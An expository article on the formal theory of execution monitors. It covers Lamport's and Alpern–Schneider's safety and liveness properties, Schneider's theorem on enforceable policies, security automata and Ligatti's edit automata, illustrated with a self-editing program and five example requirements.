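# Which properties execution monitors can enforce: safety, liveness and goals

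## Executions, safety properties and liveness properties

An execution monitor watches the actions of a running program and intervenes before a forbidden one takes effect. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that decide whether a program may open a file. The theory of execution monitors concerns which requirements a monitor can guarantee, whatever the program does. Its founding result, which Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), is that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which are, roughly, requirements that something bad never happens. People often also want a program to finish the job, or to answer every request sooner or later. Computer scientists call such requirements liveness properties.

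The distinction between safety and liveness predates the theory of monitors. It comes from work on programs in which several processes run at once and their steps can interleave in too many orders to test. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separates two things to prove about such programs: that something will not happen (safety) and that something must happen (liveness). These generalize two notions that Robert Floyd had used for ordinary programs in 1967, partial correctness (if the program stops, its result is right) and termination (the program does stop). Lamport generalized them because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024). He took the names from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems. The definitions stayed informal until Lamport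 made safety precise in 1984 and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later.

### A program that rewrites itself

Take a small program that works on a task and may change its own code along the way. It has six actions. With `edit` it changes its code. A test of the current code ends in `pass` or `fail`. With `rollback` it restores an earlier version, with `deploy` it puts the current version into use, and with `done` it completes the task. Its owners might make five requirements:

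1. No `deploy` unless a test has passed since the last `edit`.
2. After every `edit` there eventually comes a `pass` or a `rollback`.
3. The task is done at some point.
4. From some point on, no test fails.
5. Over all runs, at least 90% of tasks get done.

We treat the original code as freshly edited, so it also needs a `pass` before its first `deploy`. We also assume that a `rollback` does not count as a `pass` and that each run has one task.

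The target is the program being monitored. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe it only by a set of actions, and an execution is a finite or infinite sequence of these actions. The actions can be as fine or coarse as we choose (Schneider allows anything from single memory accesses to whole method calls). A program that stops has a finite execution, such as `edit, fail, rollback, edit, pass, deploy, done`, while a server that never shuts down has an infinite one. A prefix is a finite initial part of an execution. At any given moment, a monitor has seen only a prefix.

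A policy is any requirement on the set of executions that a target can produce. A property is a policy that judges every execution by itself. In the notation of Ligatti and colleagues, a policy P is a property if there is a test P̂ for single executions such that, for every set Σ of executions,

P(Σ) ⇔ for all σ in Σ: P̂(σ).

"The program never stops" is a property, since one can check each execution alone. Ligatti and colleagues contrast it with a policy that the cryptographic keys from all executions together must form a uniform distribution. This policy is not a property, because uniformity cannot be checked on a single execution with its single key. The absence of information flow is not a property either. As Schneider points out, whether a public value reveals a secret one depends on what the public value would have been in other executions. The claim that the program *might* finish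 its task is also not a property. It is true if at least one of the program's executions contains `done`, so an execution without `done` does not refute it.

### The two definitions

A violated safety property has a moment of violation, after which nothing helps. A liveness property has no such moment: however badly an execution has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this into two formulas. A property P is a safety property if and only if, for every execution σ,

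σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃ i ≥ 0 : ∀ β : σᵢβ ⊭ P,

and it is a liveness property if and only if

∀ α : ∃ β : αβ ⊨ P.

Here σ ⊨ P means that σ satisfies P, and σᵢ is the first i steps of σ. α ranges over finite executions and β over continuations. Alpern and Schneider used infinite sequences of program states and represented a program that stops by repeating its last state forever. Ligatti and colleagues extended the definitions to finite and infinite sequences of actions, where β may also be finite or empty.

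The formulas for safety and liveness are less symmetrical than the slogans about bad and good things. The bad thing must be a discrete event that occurs at an identifiable step i, but the good thing can be spread over an entire infinite execution, as when a process must make progress infinitely often. The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every execution satisfies.

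Requirement 1 (no untested deployment) is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular `deploy` with no `pass` since the last `edit`, and passing a test later does not undo it. The shortest violation after an edit is `edit, deploy`.

Requirement 2 (an answer to every edit) is a liveness property, because adding one `rollback` to the end of any finite execution settles all the edits before it. Alpern and Schneider call such guaranteed answers to requests leads-to properties. They rejected A. P. Sistla's stricter definition of liveness as too narrow because it excludes these properties. Under Sistla's definition, any execution that satisfies the property must still satisfy it after any finite sequence is added to the front. Requirement 2 fails this test because `done` satisfies it, since it contains no edit, but `edit, done` does not.

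Requirement 3 (completion of the task) is a liveness property because any finite execution can be made to satisfy it by appending `done`. Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) is also a liveness property, because every finite execution contains only finitely many failures and so already satisfies it. Only an infinite execution in which tests keep failing forever violates it. An observer can know from seeing `done` that requirement 3 holds, but no event establishes that requirement 4 holds while the program is still running.

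Requirement 5 (the success rate) is not a property, because it applies to executions taken together. Such requirements are now called hyperproperties. In a set of ten different executions, nine with `done` and one without, the success rate is exactly 90%, so the set meets the requirement. If the requirement were a property, each of the ten would have to meet it by itself. The set containing only the failed execution would then meet it too, with a success rate of zero. This classification depends on what counts as one execution. A single endless execution that works through a queue of tasks has its own success rate, and a requirement on that rate would be a property.

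### Why an idle program is safe

A program that takes no action has one execution, the empty one. It satisfies requirement 1, because it never deploys anything, but fails requirement 3. It also satisfies requirements 2 and 4, because it makes no edits and runs no tests, so some liveness properties hold even for a program that does nothing. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, observes that such a program satisfies most safety properties. He recommends checking liveness partly because a mistake in the program's description can leave it unable to do anything, and a proof of safety may succeed for that reason alone.

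Schneider illustrates the same point with a sale. Suppose that after a customer pays, the seller may take no action except to deliver the service. This is a safety property, and a seller who takes the money and then does nothing does not violate it. The stronger requirement that payment guarantees service is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the service could still come.

A liveness property requires eventual success but sets no deadline, and Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory. He defends it on practical grounds, because proving that a program finishes at all is easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, and a program that never finishes cannot finish in time. "No user waits for ever" is a liveness property, but setting a fixed maximum wait turns it into a safety property, because the violation then occurs at a definite moment, when a user's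 wait exceeds the maximum.

### Every property combines the two

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Let P be the requirement that the program eventually deploys and that a test passes before the first `deploy`. If an execution begins with `deploy`, no continuation can satisfy P, so P is not a liveness property. An endless run of edits also violates P, but each of its finite prefixes can be extended with `pass, deploy` to satisfy P, so P is not a safety property.

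Yet Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, including one like this, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part, C, is the set of all executions whose every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P. It is the strictest safety property that P implies. In the example, C contains the executions with no `deploy` before the first `pass`, including those that never deploy. The liveness part, L, contains all executions except those that are in C but violate P. In the example, these exceptions are the executions without a `deploy`, so L requires the program to deploy at some point. An execution satisfies P exactly when it is in both C and L.

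L is always a liveness property, because every finite execution α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation lies in L. If none does, α rules out membership in C, so every continuation of α lies outside C and hence in L. Alpern and Schneider gave the proof in topological terms, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense sets. Floyd's division of total correctness into partial correctness and termination is an example of splitting a property into a safety property and a liveness property.

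Awkwardly, if there are at least two different states, every property is also the conjunction of two *liveness* properties. The same construction works with actions. For a property P, one liveness property is "P holds, or the execution ends in an endless run of `edit`", and the other is "P holds, or the execution ends in an endless run of `fail`". Any finite execution can be extended to satisfy either of them, but no execution ends in both ways, so their conjunction is P. Even requirement 1, a pure safety property, can be split like this, so two requirements can together forbid a single `deploy` even though every finite execution can be extended to satisfy either one.

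Gordon Plotkin, whose topological characterization the proof relies on, disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. Dederichs and Weber later called arbitrary liveness properties problematic. In *Preserving liveness*, Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) agreed with the observation but attributed the problem to the nature of liveness, not its definition. That seems right, and a program that rewrites itself illustrates the difficulty. The definition requires only that a continuation exist among all sequences of actions, not that this particular target can produce it. Suppose the program deletes both its test routine and its rollback routine and cannot restore them. Under the definition, requirement 2 can still be met, since a `rollback` would satisfy it, but the program can no longer perform one. Lamport calls the missing condition machine closure. A safety property S, here the description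 of the steps the program can take, and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite execution that satisfies S has a continuation that satisfies both.

### Two words with other meanings

In the theory of concurrent programs, "fairness" concerns scheduling. In 1977 Lamport had to exclude executions in which a process that has not halted stays frozen forever, because nothing about liveness can be proved if the scheduler may leave a process waiting indefinitely. By Lamport's account, fairness came to mean that no process starves, although some computer scientists wanted it to guarantee each process its proper share of processor time. The two common forms are weak and strong fairness. Suppose that editing and testing are separate processes and that a test cannot start during an edit. Weak fairness guarantees the testing process a turn if, from some point on, it is always able to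 run. If repeated edits leave it able to run only intermittently, it needs strong fairness, which guarantees a turn to any process that is able to run infinitely often. Both are liveness properties because, whatever has happened so far, the waiting process may still get its turn.

Fairness in the sense of equal treatment of groups is different from fairness in scheduling. Approving applications from two groups at the same rate is a statistical requirement, like requirement 5 or the uniform distribution of keys, so a single approval or refusal cannot satisfy or violate it. A scheduler can eventually process every applicant even if the program it schedules rejects one group twice as often as the other.

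"Safety" has a narrower sense here than in everyday speech. It refers to the form of a requirement, regardless of whether a breach would cause harm. A rule against two edits in a row is a safety property even if breaking it would harm nobody. The rule that the program must eventually roll back a dangerous edit is a liveness property, though most people would call it a safety rule. The two senses often overlap in practice, and Schneider notes that safety-critical systems are mostly concerned with safety properties in Lamport's sense. But an execution that deploys harmful code satisfies requirement 1 if the code has passed its test.

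## Schneider's theorem on monitors that can only halt a program

The idea that a monitor can prevent actions but cannot bring them about is older than Schneider's proof. Many secure systems rely on a security kernel, a small trusted component that controls all access to data, so that nobody has to trust the rest of the software. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could guarantee other properties in the same way. He concluded that it can rule out certain faults of commission, where a system does something it should not, but cannot rule out faults of omission, where a system fails to do something it should.

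A kernel can influence the programs that run on it only by withholding operations from them. For example, a program cannot write into another program's memory if neither the kernel nor anything else provides a way to do it. A kernel can also require certain steps to happen in order, such as aiming before firing, but it cannot make a program aim well.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, specified a kernel of this kind and restated Rushby's formal condition for it:

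∀ α ∈ op\* : P(α).

Here op\* contains every finite sequence of operations, from inside or outside the kernel, and P is the property that the kernel must maintain. In Ammann's example, one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light during normal operation, and a light must stay yellow for a set time before it turns red. The rest of the controller's software may issue any commands in any order, because the kernel blocks those that would break the rules. The kernel cannot prevent faults of omission, because op\* includes the empty sequence and P therefore cannot require that anything happen. For example, an intersection where all the lights stay red forever satisfies the rule about conflicting directions.

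Schneider points out that Rushby's argument was informal and applied only to the operations that a kernel provides. Schneider instead allowed arbitrary actions and identified which features of a monitor the conclusion depends on.

### Three limits on a monitor

The theorem concerns a class of mechanisms Schneider calls EM, for execution monitoring. A mechanism in EM observes only the target's steps, and it can intervene only by terminating the target when the next step would violate the policy. Security kernels belong to this class. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers because they examine a program's text and can draw conclusions about all its possible executions. He also excludes tools that alter a program before it runs.

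The proof derives the conditions a policy must meet for a monitor that can only halt a program to enforce it. Such a monitor observes only the current execution, so its test P̂ must apply to single executions. The policy must therefore be a property. A ban on information flow is not a property, so this kind of monitor cannot enforce it.

Nor can a monitor see the future. Consider the rule that a program must close every file it opens. The execution `open` breaks the rule, while `open, close` satisfies it. When the target is about to open a file, the monitor cannot know whether it will ever close it, and the target might stop directly afterwards. To be certain of preventing a violation, the monitor must block `open`, but then it also prevents the acceptable execution `open, close`. It avoids this dilemma only if no violation by a finite execution α can be repaired later:

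¬P̂(α) ⇒ ∀ β : ¬P̂(αβ).

Schneider calls this condition prefix closure. Put the other way round, if an execution satisfies the policy, so do all its finite prefixes.

Finally, a monitor that rejects an execution must do so after finitely many steps, since an infinite execution has no end at which to pass judgement. Every violation must therefore show in some finite prefix:

¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃ i : ¬P̂(σᵢ).

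The rule that a program may open only finitely many files does not meet this condition. A program that keeps opening files forever violates the rule, but at every step it has opened only finitely many, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it.

A policy is a safety property exactly when it satisfies both prefix closure and rejection in finite time. If σ violates a policy that meets both conditions, rejection in finite time means that some prefix σᵢ is already a violation, and prefix closure means that every continuation of σᵢ is one too. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable step and cannot be repaired, as the definition of safety requires. Conversely, if σ violates a safety property, it has a prefix σᵢ with no acceptable continuation. Since σᵢ counts as a continuation of itself, it is a violation, and the monitor can reject σ in finite time. If σ is finite, anything that extends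 σ also extends σᵢ and is therefore a violation, which gives prefix closure.

This establishes the theorem that no mechanism in EM enforces a policy that is not a safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) point out that the argument rests on two requirements Schneider left implicit: soundness, which means that the monitor lets no violation through, and transparency, which means that it never halts an acceptable execution. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce the policy in the file example by blocking every `open`.

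Recent work on AI agents still starts from this result. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for the skills that agents use, and takes safety properties as the theoretical limit of what a monitor can enforce by aborting violations. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) opens its account of earlier research with the same limit.

### Security automata

Schneider specified enforceable policies with what he called security automata. A security automaton consists of

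- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states,
- a countable set I of input symbols, here the target's actions, and
- a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the possible next states for each state and action.

The automaton tracks a set Q′ of current states, initially Q₀. When it reads an action s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If Q′ becomes empty, the automaton rejects the execution. It accepts any execution, finite or infinite, on which this never happens. Because an execution doesn't have to reach a goal state, the automaton can express prohibitions but not obligations.

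Schneider's first example is a policy against leaking the contents of files, under which a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The automaton has two states and starts in "no file read". From there, `FileRead` leads to "file read", and every other action leaves the state unchanged. In "file read" there is no transition for `Send`, and every other action leaves the state unchanged. Suppose that a program attempts `Send, FileRead, Compute, Send`:

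| Next action | State before | State after | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Send` | no file read | no file read | allows it |
| `FileRead` | no file read | file read | allows it |
| `Compute` | file read | file read | allows it |
| `Send` | file read | none | halts the program |

To enforce the policy, the monitor simulates the automaton while the target runs. The monitor passes each action to the simulation before the target performs it. If the automaton has a transition for the action, the target may proceed. Otherwise the monitor terminates the target, so the last `Send` never takes effect.

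For larger policies, encoding the state in variables is easier than listing every state. Schneider's automaton for access control stores a set of principals (users or programs), a set of objects and a set of rights. It allows a principal to operate on an object only if the principal has the necessary right. It checks attempts to grant or remove a right in the same way before updating the set of rights. Schneider saw no value in distinguishing such changes to the rules from ordinary operations.

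The automaton for Schneider's example of a sale shows the limits of halting. After a customer C pays, with the action `pay(C)`, the automaton accepts only `serve(C)`, the delivery to C. If the seller's program attempts anything else, the monitor terminates it, so the execution ends with `pay(C)` and the customer gets nothing. The customer also gets nothing if the program stops by itself after the payment, and the monitor doesn't intervene because there is no action to check. A halting monitor can guarantee that nobody pays without being served only by blocking `pay(C)`, which prevents all sales.

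### Safety properties that a halting monitor cannot enforce

The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that these monitors cannot enforce. Schneider takes his example from Virgil Gligor, who defined a resource as available if no user goes without it for longer than a fixed number of seconds. Like any fixed maximum wait, this is a safety property. But an automaton for it has to read the passage of time as an input, and no monitor can stop time from passing. Suppose the limit is three seconds and a user has already waited for three. If the monitor halts the program, the user keeps waiting, and the wait exceeds the limit anyway.

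If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. When the user has waited for the maximum number of steps, the monitor halts the program before the next one. The count never exceeds the limit, but the user still does not get the resource. In effect, this limits how long a program may run while somebody is waiting, whereas a limit in seconds applies to the wait itself, which is presumably what users care about.

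The two versions differ because a monitor can prevent further execution steps by halting the target, but it can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues later built a general theory on this distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe.

A monitor can still enforce some policies about time. Ammann's kernel, for example, enforces a minimum time for yellow traffic lights. A traffic engineer sets the minimum, between 3 and 25.5 seconds, and the kernel prevents the light from turning red any earlier. Enforcing a minimum wait only requires blocking an action that comes too soon. A halting monitor cannot enforce a maximum wait, because it cannot produce the required action before time runs out.

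A safety property can also be unenforceable because no algorithm can recognize its violations. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) therefore treats the original class of policies as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor can block all violations and nothing else if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite executions are violations.

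### What the monitor needs

Even for a policy that a security automaton can express, enforcement depends on several assumptions about the computer, the target and the monitor.

An automaton may have infinitely many states, but a real monitor has only finite storage. Schneider gives the example of a policy that requires a variable x to equal, at each step, the sum of all its earlier values. To check this, the monitor has to store a sum that can grow without bound. Schneider did not expect this limit to matter in practice, because the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage.

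The monitor must also have enough control over the target to stop it from producing further inputs, an assumption that does not hold for the clock.

The monitor must also see every relevant action, and what it sees must correspond to what the target does. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and achieving it can require detailed knowledge of the target. The ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of `Send` covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. If the definition omits one, the automaton will accept executions that leak the file, even though the proof that it enforces its policy is still correct.

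Complete mediation can also add a lot of overhead. If the automaton's inputs are full states of the machine, the monitor has to run on every instruction. The overhead is low when the relevant actions, such as file operations, already cause a trap, an automatic transfer of control to the operating system. Schneider also proposes not running the monitor on actions that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. This makes memory protection practical, because the hardware can let ordinary memory accesses pass and trap only the others. But a target can then evade the monitor by corrupting the filter that selects which actions to check.

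Finally, the monitor must be isolated so that the target cannot change the automaton's state or transitions. This is possible even when the monitor is inside the target. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes, called SASI, that insert the automaton into the target's object code for Intel's x86 processors or the Java virtual machine. Only the inserted code can access the variables that hold the automaton's state. Users must then trust the tool that inserts the code. If the target can rewrite itself, they must also make sure that `edit` cannot reach the inserted code.

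### Combining and tightening policies

Safety properties are prefix closed, so cutting an execution short never makes it violate one. This makes halting monitors easy to combine. If several monitors watch the same target and each may halt it, together they enforce the conjunction of their policies. Designers can therefore split a complicated policy into simple ones and place each monitor where the relevant actions occur, for instance on separate computers in a network. This reduces communication between the computers, and enforcing the policy of one component requires trusting only that component.

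Ammann's traffic light has two layers of protection that complement each other in a similar way. A hardware unit outside the controller checks that at least 2.6 seconds pass between the end of one green light and the start of a conflicting one. This minimum is low because the unit applies it to all intersections. The kernel inside the controller has the settings for its own intersection, so it can reject a delay of five seconds where the traffic engineer requires six. The hardware unit can detect conflicting signals caused by a short circuit, even when the controller's commands were correct.

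If a policy P′ implies a policy P, then a monitor that enforces P′ also guarantees P. Designers can use this when P is not a safety property. According to Schneider, monitors that are said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies its absence. The stricter policy may also forbid executions that the original allows, sometimes many of them. In the extreme case, P′ allows no executions, so it implies every other policy, but a system that complies with it is unusable.

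### Is halting too drastic?

Schneider anticipated the complaint that terminating a program for a single attempted violation is draconian. The monitor could instead notify the target that a step is unacceptable, and the target could replace it with another. He replies that monitors able to choose between notifying and halting would enforce exactly the same policies as before, while monitors that always had to notify would enforce fewer, because some safety properties do not allow every execution to continue. His example is a maximum wait for a resource, measured in execution steps. Once the wait has reached the limit, a target that cannot grant the resource in its next step has no acceptable step left, so the monitor has to halt it.

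This reply addresses what monitors can enforce, but not the harm that halting can cause. Ammann treats an interruption of service at a traffic light as itself a safety concern. One advantage of his kernel is that it can suppress an unsafe command and give the controller a chance to recover. An aircraft's flight control may have no safe alternative to normal service.

The reply also depends on the target choosing the replacement. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later let the monitor itself suppress and insert actions, so it can enforce properties outside Schneider's class.

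### The five requirements under a halting monitor

Requirement 1 (no untested deployment) is enforceable, and its automaton needs only two states. It starts in "untested". A `pass` moves it to "tested", and an `edit` returns it to "untested". Only "tested" has a transition for `deploy`, and all other actions leave the state unchanged. If the program attempts `edit, fail, edit, deploy`, the monitor halts it before the `deploy`.

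The automaton enforces the requirement as written, which may differ from what the owners meant. Suppose the program makes two edits, passes a test and then rolls back to the untested version between the two edits. The automaton is still in the "tested" state, so the monitor allows a `deploy`. Schneider recommends looking for such gaps by proving consequences of the formal policy or running the automaton on various scenarios.

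Requirement 2 (an answer to every edit) is not prefix-closed, since `edit` violates it and `edit, rollback` does not. A stricter safety property can still guarantee it, but the monitor would then have to stop the program from ever changing its own code. Any execution that contains an edit has a prefix that ends with that edit, still unanswered. A safety property that implies requirement 2 must exclude this prefix, and therefore the whole execution.

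Requirement 3 (completion of the task) also lacks prefix closure. The empty execution violates it, so a monitor cannot satisfy it by halting the program at the very start. The only safety property that implies requirement 3 is the one that allows no execution at all, so even a drastic restriction does not help.

Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) is prefix closed, because every finite execution satisfies it. It is unenforceable because no violation can be detected in finite time. Halting is more useful in this case, because a monitor that halts the program at its hundredth failed test guarantees that the failures end. But it also halts programs whose hundredth failure would have been their last, and a higher limit would only shift this problem to programs with more failures.

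Requirement 5 (the success rate) is not a property, so no monitor that judges executions one at a time can enforce it exactly. A stricter property would have to guarantee the success rate for every set of executions, including a set with only one member, so it would have to require `done` in each execution, which is requirement 3.

Enforcing requirement 1 can even cause violations of other requirements. Suppose the program is about to perform `edit, deploy, rollback, done`. It would briefly deploy untested code, but it would also answer its edit and complete its task. The monitor halts it before the `deploy`, leaving only `edit`. This violates requirements 2 and 3 and lowers the success rate in requirement 5. Halting cannot cause a violation of a safety property, but it can cause a violation of a liveness property that the program would have satisfied by itself.

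## Edit automata, monitors that hold back and insert actions

Schneider's automata only accept or reject executions. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) instead treats a monitor as a transformer that reads the sequence of actions the target attempts and outputs the sequence that takes effect. Monitors in use at the time already did more than halt programs. Erlingsson and Schneider's monitors, for instance, could run arbitrary code in response to a violation. But as far as Bauer and colleagues knew, nobody had worked out formally which policies such a monitor could enforce.

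Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguish four kinds of monitor by what they can do with the target's next action:

- A truncation automaton lets the action through or halts the target. This is Schneider's monitor in new terms.
- A suppression automaton can also drop the action and let the target carry on.
- An insertion automaton cannot drop single actions, but besides accepting and halting it can add actions of its own to the output.
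- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

Formally, an edit automaton has a set of states Q, an initial state q₀ and a transition function

δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}),

where A is the set of actions and · is the empty sequence. Given the current state and the target's next action, δ yields a new state and either an action or ·. If it yields an action, the automaton outputs that action and leaves the target's own action waiting. If it yields ·, the automaton consumes the target's action and outputs nothing. These two moves are enough. To accept an action, the automaton inserts a copy of it and then suppresses the original. To halt the target, it suppresses everything from then on. In either move it reacts to something that the target attempts, so a target that attempts nothing gets no reaction.

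### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that may write whatever it likes could guarantee any property that some execution satisfies. It would ignore the target and always produce the same valid sequence. Ligatti and colleagues call a guarantee about the output alone conservative enforcement, and they ask for more. A sound monitor, as before, lets no violation through. Transparency now means that the monitor preserves the meaning of every execution that already satisfies the property, even if it changes some of the actions. A monitor that is both sound and transparent is an effective enforcer: for every execution σ there is an output τ such that

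1. the monitor turns σ into τ,
2. P̂(τ), and
3. P̂(σ) ⇒ σ ≅ τ.

The sign ≅ stands for equivalence, and what counts as equivalent depends on the system. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. The only restriction is that the property must not distinguish between equivalent executions. For an invalid σ, the definition requires only a valid τ, so the output need not resemble what the program attempted.

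How much a monitor can enforce depends on which sequences of actions count as equivalent. Suppose users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated log-in followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can then enforce the rule by dropping every unauthenticated log-in. An insertion automaton cannot enforce this rule, but it can enforce another that a suppression automaton cannot. On the San Francisco cable car, a passenger has to show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the insertion automaton inserts the action of showing one to the driver, assuming the monitor has a ticket to show.

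Even a truncation automaton can enforce some non-safety properties if it may replace an execution with an equivalent one. Suppose a program must first close a log-in window and may then reopen and close it any number of times, and that any such sequence is equivalent to closing it once. This is not a safety property, because `close, open` violates it but `close, open, close` satisfies it. The automaton can enforce it by allowing the first `close` and then halting the program, since the result is equivalent to every valid execution that begins with `close`.

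Most of the theorems use a stricter standard, under which the monitor must output a valid execution unchanged. Suppression alone no longer helps, because the output would lack an action that the valid execution needs, and insertion alone doesn't help because the output would contain an extra action. An edit automaton can do both, so it can suppress an action and reinsert it later.

### Editing without delay gains nothing

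Ligatti and colleagues also examined precise enforcement, under which the monitor must output each action of a valid execution before it reads the next one, so it cannot hold those actions back and output them later. They proved that if the target may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton can precisely enforce the safety properties and no others.

The proof extends the dilemma of the program that opens a file and may or may not close it. Suppose the monitor reads an action that violates the property, but later actions could repair the violation. The monitor cannot let the action through, because the target may stop there. But if it suppresses the action, inserts another or halts the target, it no longer keeps pace with the valid execution that might still follow. For a monitor that has to keep pace with the target, this confirms Schneider's view that replacing unacceptable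 steps enforces no more properties than halting does.

Under the strict standard, edit automata get all their extra enforcement power from delaying the program's actions. Such delay is often impossible in interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can choose the next.

### Infinite renewal properties

For truncation automata, Ligatti and colleagues turned Schneider's upper bound into an exact one. Under the strict standard, a truncation automaton can enforce a property P̂ if and only if

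1. P̂ is a safety property,
2. the empty execution satisfies it, P̂(·), and
3. an algorithm can decide P̂(σ) for every finite σ.

The bound is exact because the monitor in their model can stop any action, so the model has no unstoppable actions such as clock ticks. The second condition rules out only one safety property, the one that no execution satisfies. If the empty execution violates a safety property, then every execution violates it, because every execution extends the empty one, and a monitor would have no valid output.

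Edit automata at first seemed to have no comparable limit. The analysis of 2003 covered only finite executions, and there an edit automaton can enforce every property that an algorithm can decide and the empty execution satisfies. The limit appears with programs that may run forever. A property is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite execution σ,

P̂(σ) ⇔ infinitely many prefixes of σ satisfy P̂.

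Under a renewal property, an infinite execution is valid if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes are valid, so it may become invalid repeatedly as long as it always recovers. The definition doesn't restrict finite executions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce every renewal property that meets conditions 2 and 3 above.

Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a valid execution are valid and an invalid execution has no valid prefix after the violation. Requirement 1 (no untested deployment) is therefore a renewal property. Requirement 2 (an answer to every edit) is one too, although it is a liveness property. Each `pass` or `rollback` answers all the edits before it, so the prefix that ends there is valid. If a valid execution has infinitely many edits, it also has infinitely many of these answers. If the edits stop, every prefix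 that includes the answer to the last edit is valid. If an edit never gets an answer, no prefix that contains it is valid.

Some renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a user may obtain credentials any number of times and then logs in, and may repeat this indefinitely, but must never log in as "root", the all-powerful administrator. This is not a safety property, because an execution is invalid while the user has credentials but hasn't logged in, and logging in makes it valid again. It isn't a liveness property either, because nothing can repair a log-in as root. (On a system without the root action, it is a liveness property.) Database transactions follow the same pattern, since they can leave the data inconsistent halfway through and make it consistent again by the end.

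Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) is not a renewal property. Every finite execution satisfies it, so an execution in which tests fail forever has infinitely many valid prefixes but is itself invalid. A transparent monitor has to output each of these prefixes because the program might stop there, so over time it outputs every action of the invalid execution. The requirement that a program terminate is also not a renewal property, for the same reason.

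### Withholding actions until they are valid

The proof for renewal properties includes a method for building the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues give it a state that consists of the actions it has output, the actions it is withholding, and a flag that records whether it is releasing them. When the target attempts an action a, the monitor checks whether the sequence of outputs, withheld actions and a satisfies the property. If it does, the monitor releases all the withheld actions in their original order, followed by a. If not, the monitor withholds a as well. The monitor needs the flag only because the formal automaton outputs one action per step.

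While it holds actions back, the monitor makes it appear to the target that all its actions have gone through. Databases do something similar with intentions files, which store a transaction's intended changes until it is complete.

Suppose that the monitor enforces requirement 2 and that the program attempts `edit, fail, edit, pass, deploy, done`:

| Next action | What the monitor does | Still withheld |
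|---|---|---|
| `edit` | withholds it | `edit` |
| `fail` | withholds it | `edit, fail` |
| `edit` | withholds it | `edit, fail, edit` |
| `pass` | releases all four actions | nothing |
| `deploy` | lets it through | nothing |
| `done` | lets it through | nothing |

The output is identical to the input. This improves on halting, because a halting monitor can guarantee requirement 2 only by forbidding the program to edit itself at all. The edit automaton allows any edit that eventually gets its answer. The test is meaningful only if it runs on a copy of the edited code while the old code stays in place, which the model assumes is possible.

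Now suppose that the program edits itself, deploys the result and completes its task, but that the new code fails every test from then on and the program never rolls it back:

| Next action | What the monitor does | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| `edit` | withholds it | `edit` |
| `deploy` | withholds it | `edit, deploy` |
| `done` | withholds it | `edit, deploy, done` |
| `fail` | withholds it | `edit, deploy, done, fail` |
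| `fail`, and so on | withholds each one | a sequence that keeps growing |

The output is empty, and it satisfies requirement 2 because it contains no edit. The monitor withheld the unanswered edit and everything after it, including `done`, without bringing about a `pass` or a `rollback`. The program finished its task, but an observer cannot distinguish it from an idle program.

An edit automaton can insert a `rollback` itself, but it cannot do so transparently. If it stops waiting after the hundredth failure and outputs the edit, the failures and a `rollback`, the program's next action may be `pass`. The monitor would then have added a `rollback` to a valid execution.

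### The exact bound

Renewal properties almost exhaust what edit automata can enforce under the strict standard. Trouble arises when a valid infinite execution has only finitely many valid prefixes. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. Let oᵢ be the action that opens resource i and cᵢ the action that closes it, and consider

o₁, o₂, c₁, o₃, c₂, o₄, c₃, …

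The program eventually closes each resource it opens, so the whole execution is valid. But after the first step it always has at least one resource open, so the only valid prefix is the empty one. A monitor that withholds actions until the sequence is valid would therefore withhold these actions forever. It could not release any of them earlier, because the program might then stop and leave a resource open. Two resources are enough to cause this problem if the program always reopens one before it closes the other. With a single resource the problem does not arise, because each opening and closing forms a complete transaction.

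The same could happen to requirement 2, which is a renewal property only because one `pass` settles all earlier edits. If the program had two modules with a separate test for each, it could edit module A while B awaits its test, then edit B again while A awaits its test, and so on. Every edit would eventually get its `pass`, but one would always be outstanding, so the monitor would never release anything after the first edit. Testing both modules together would make requirement 2 a renewal property again.

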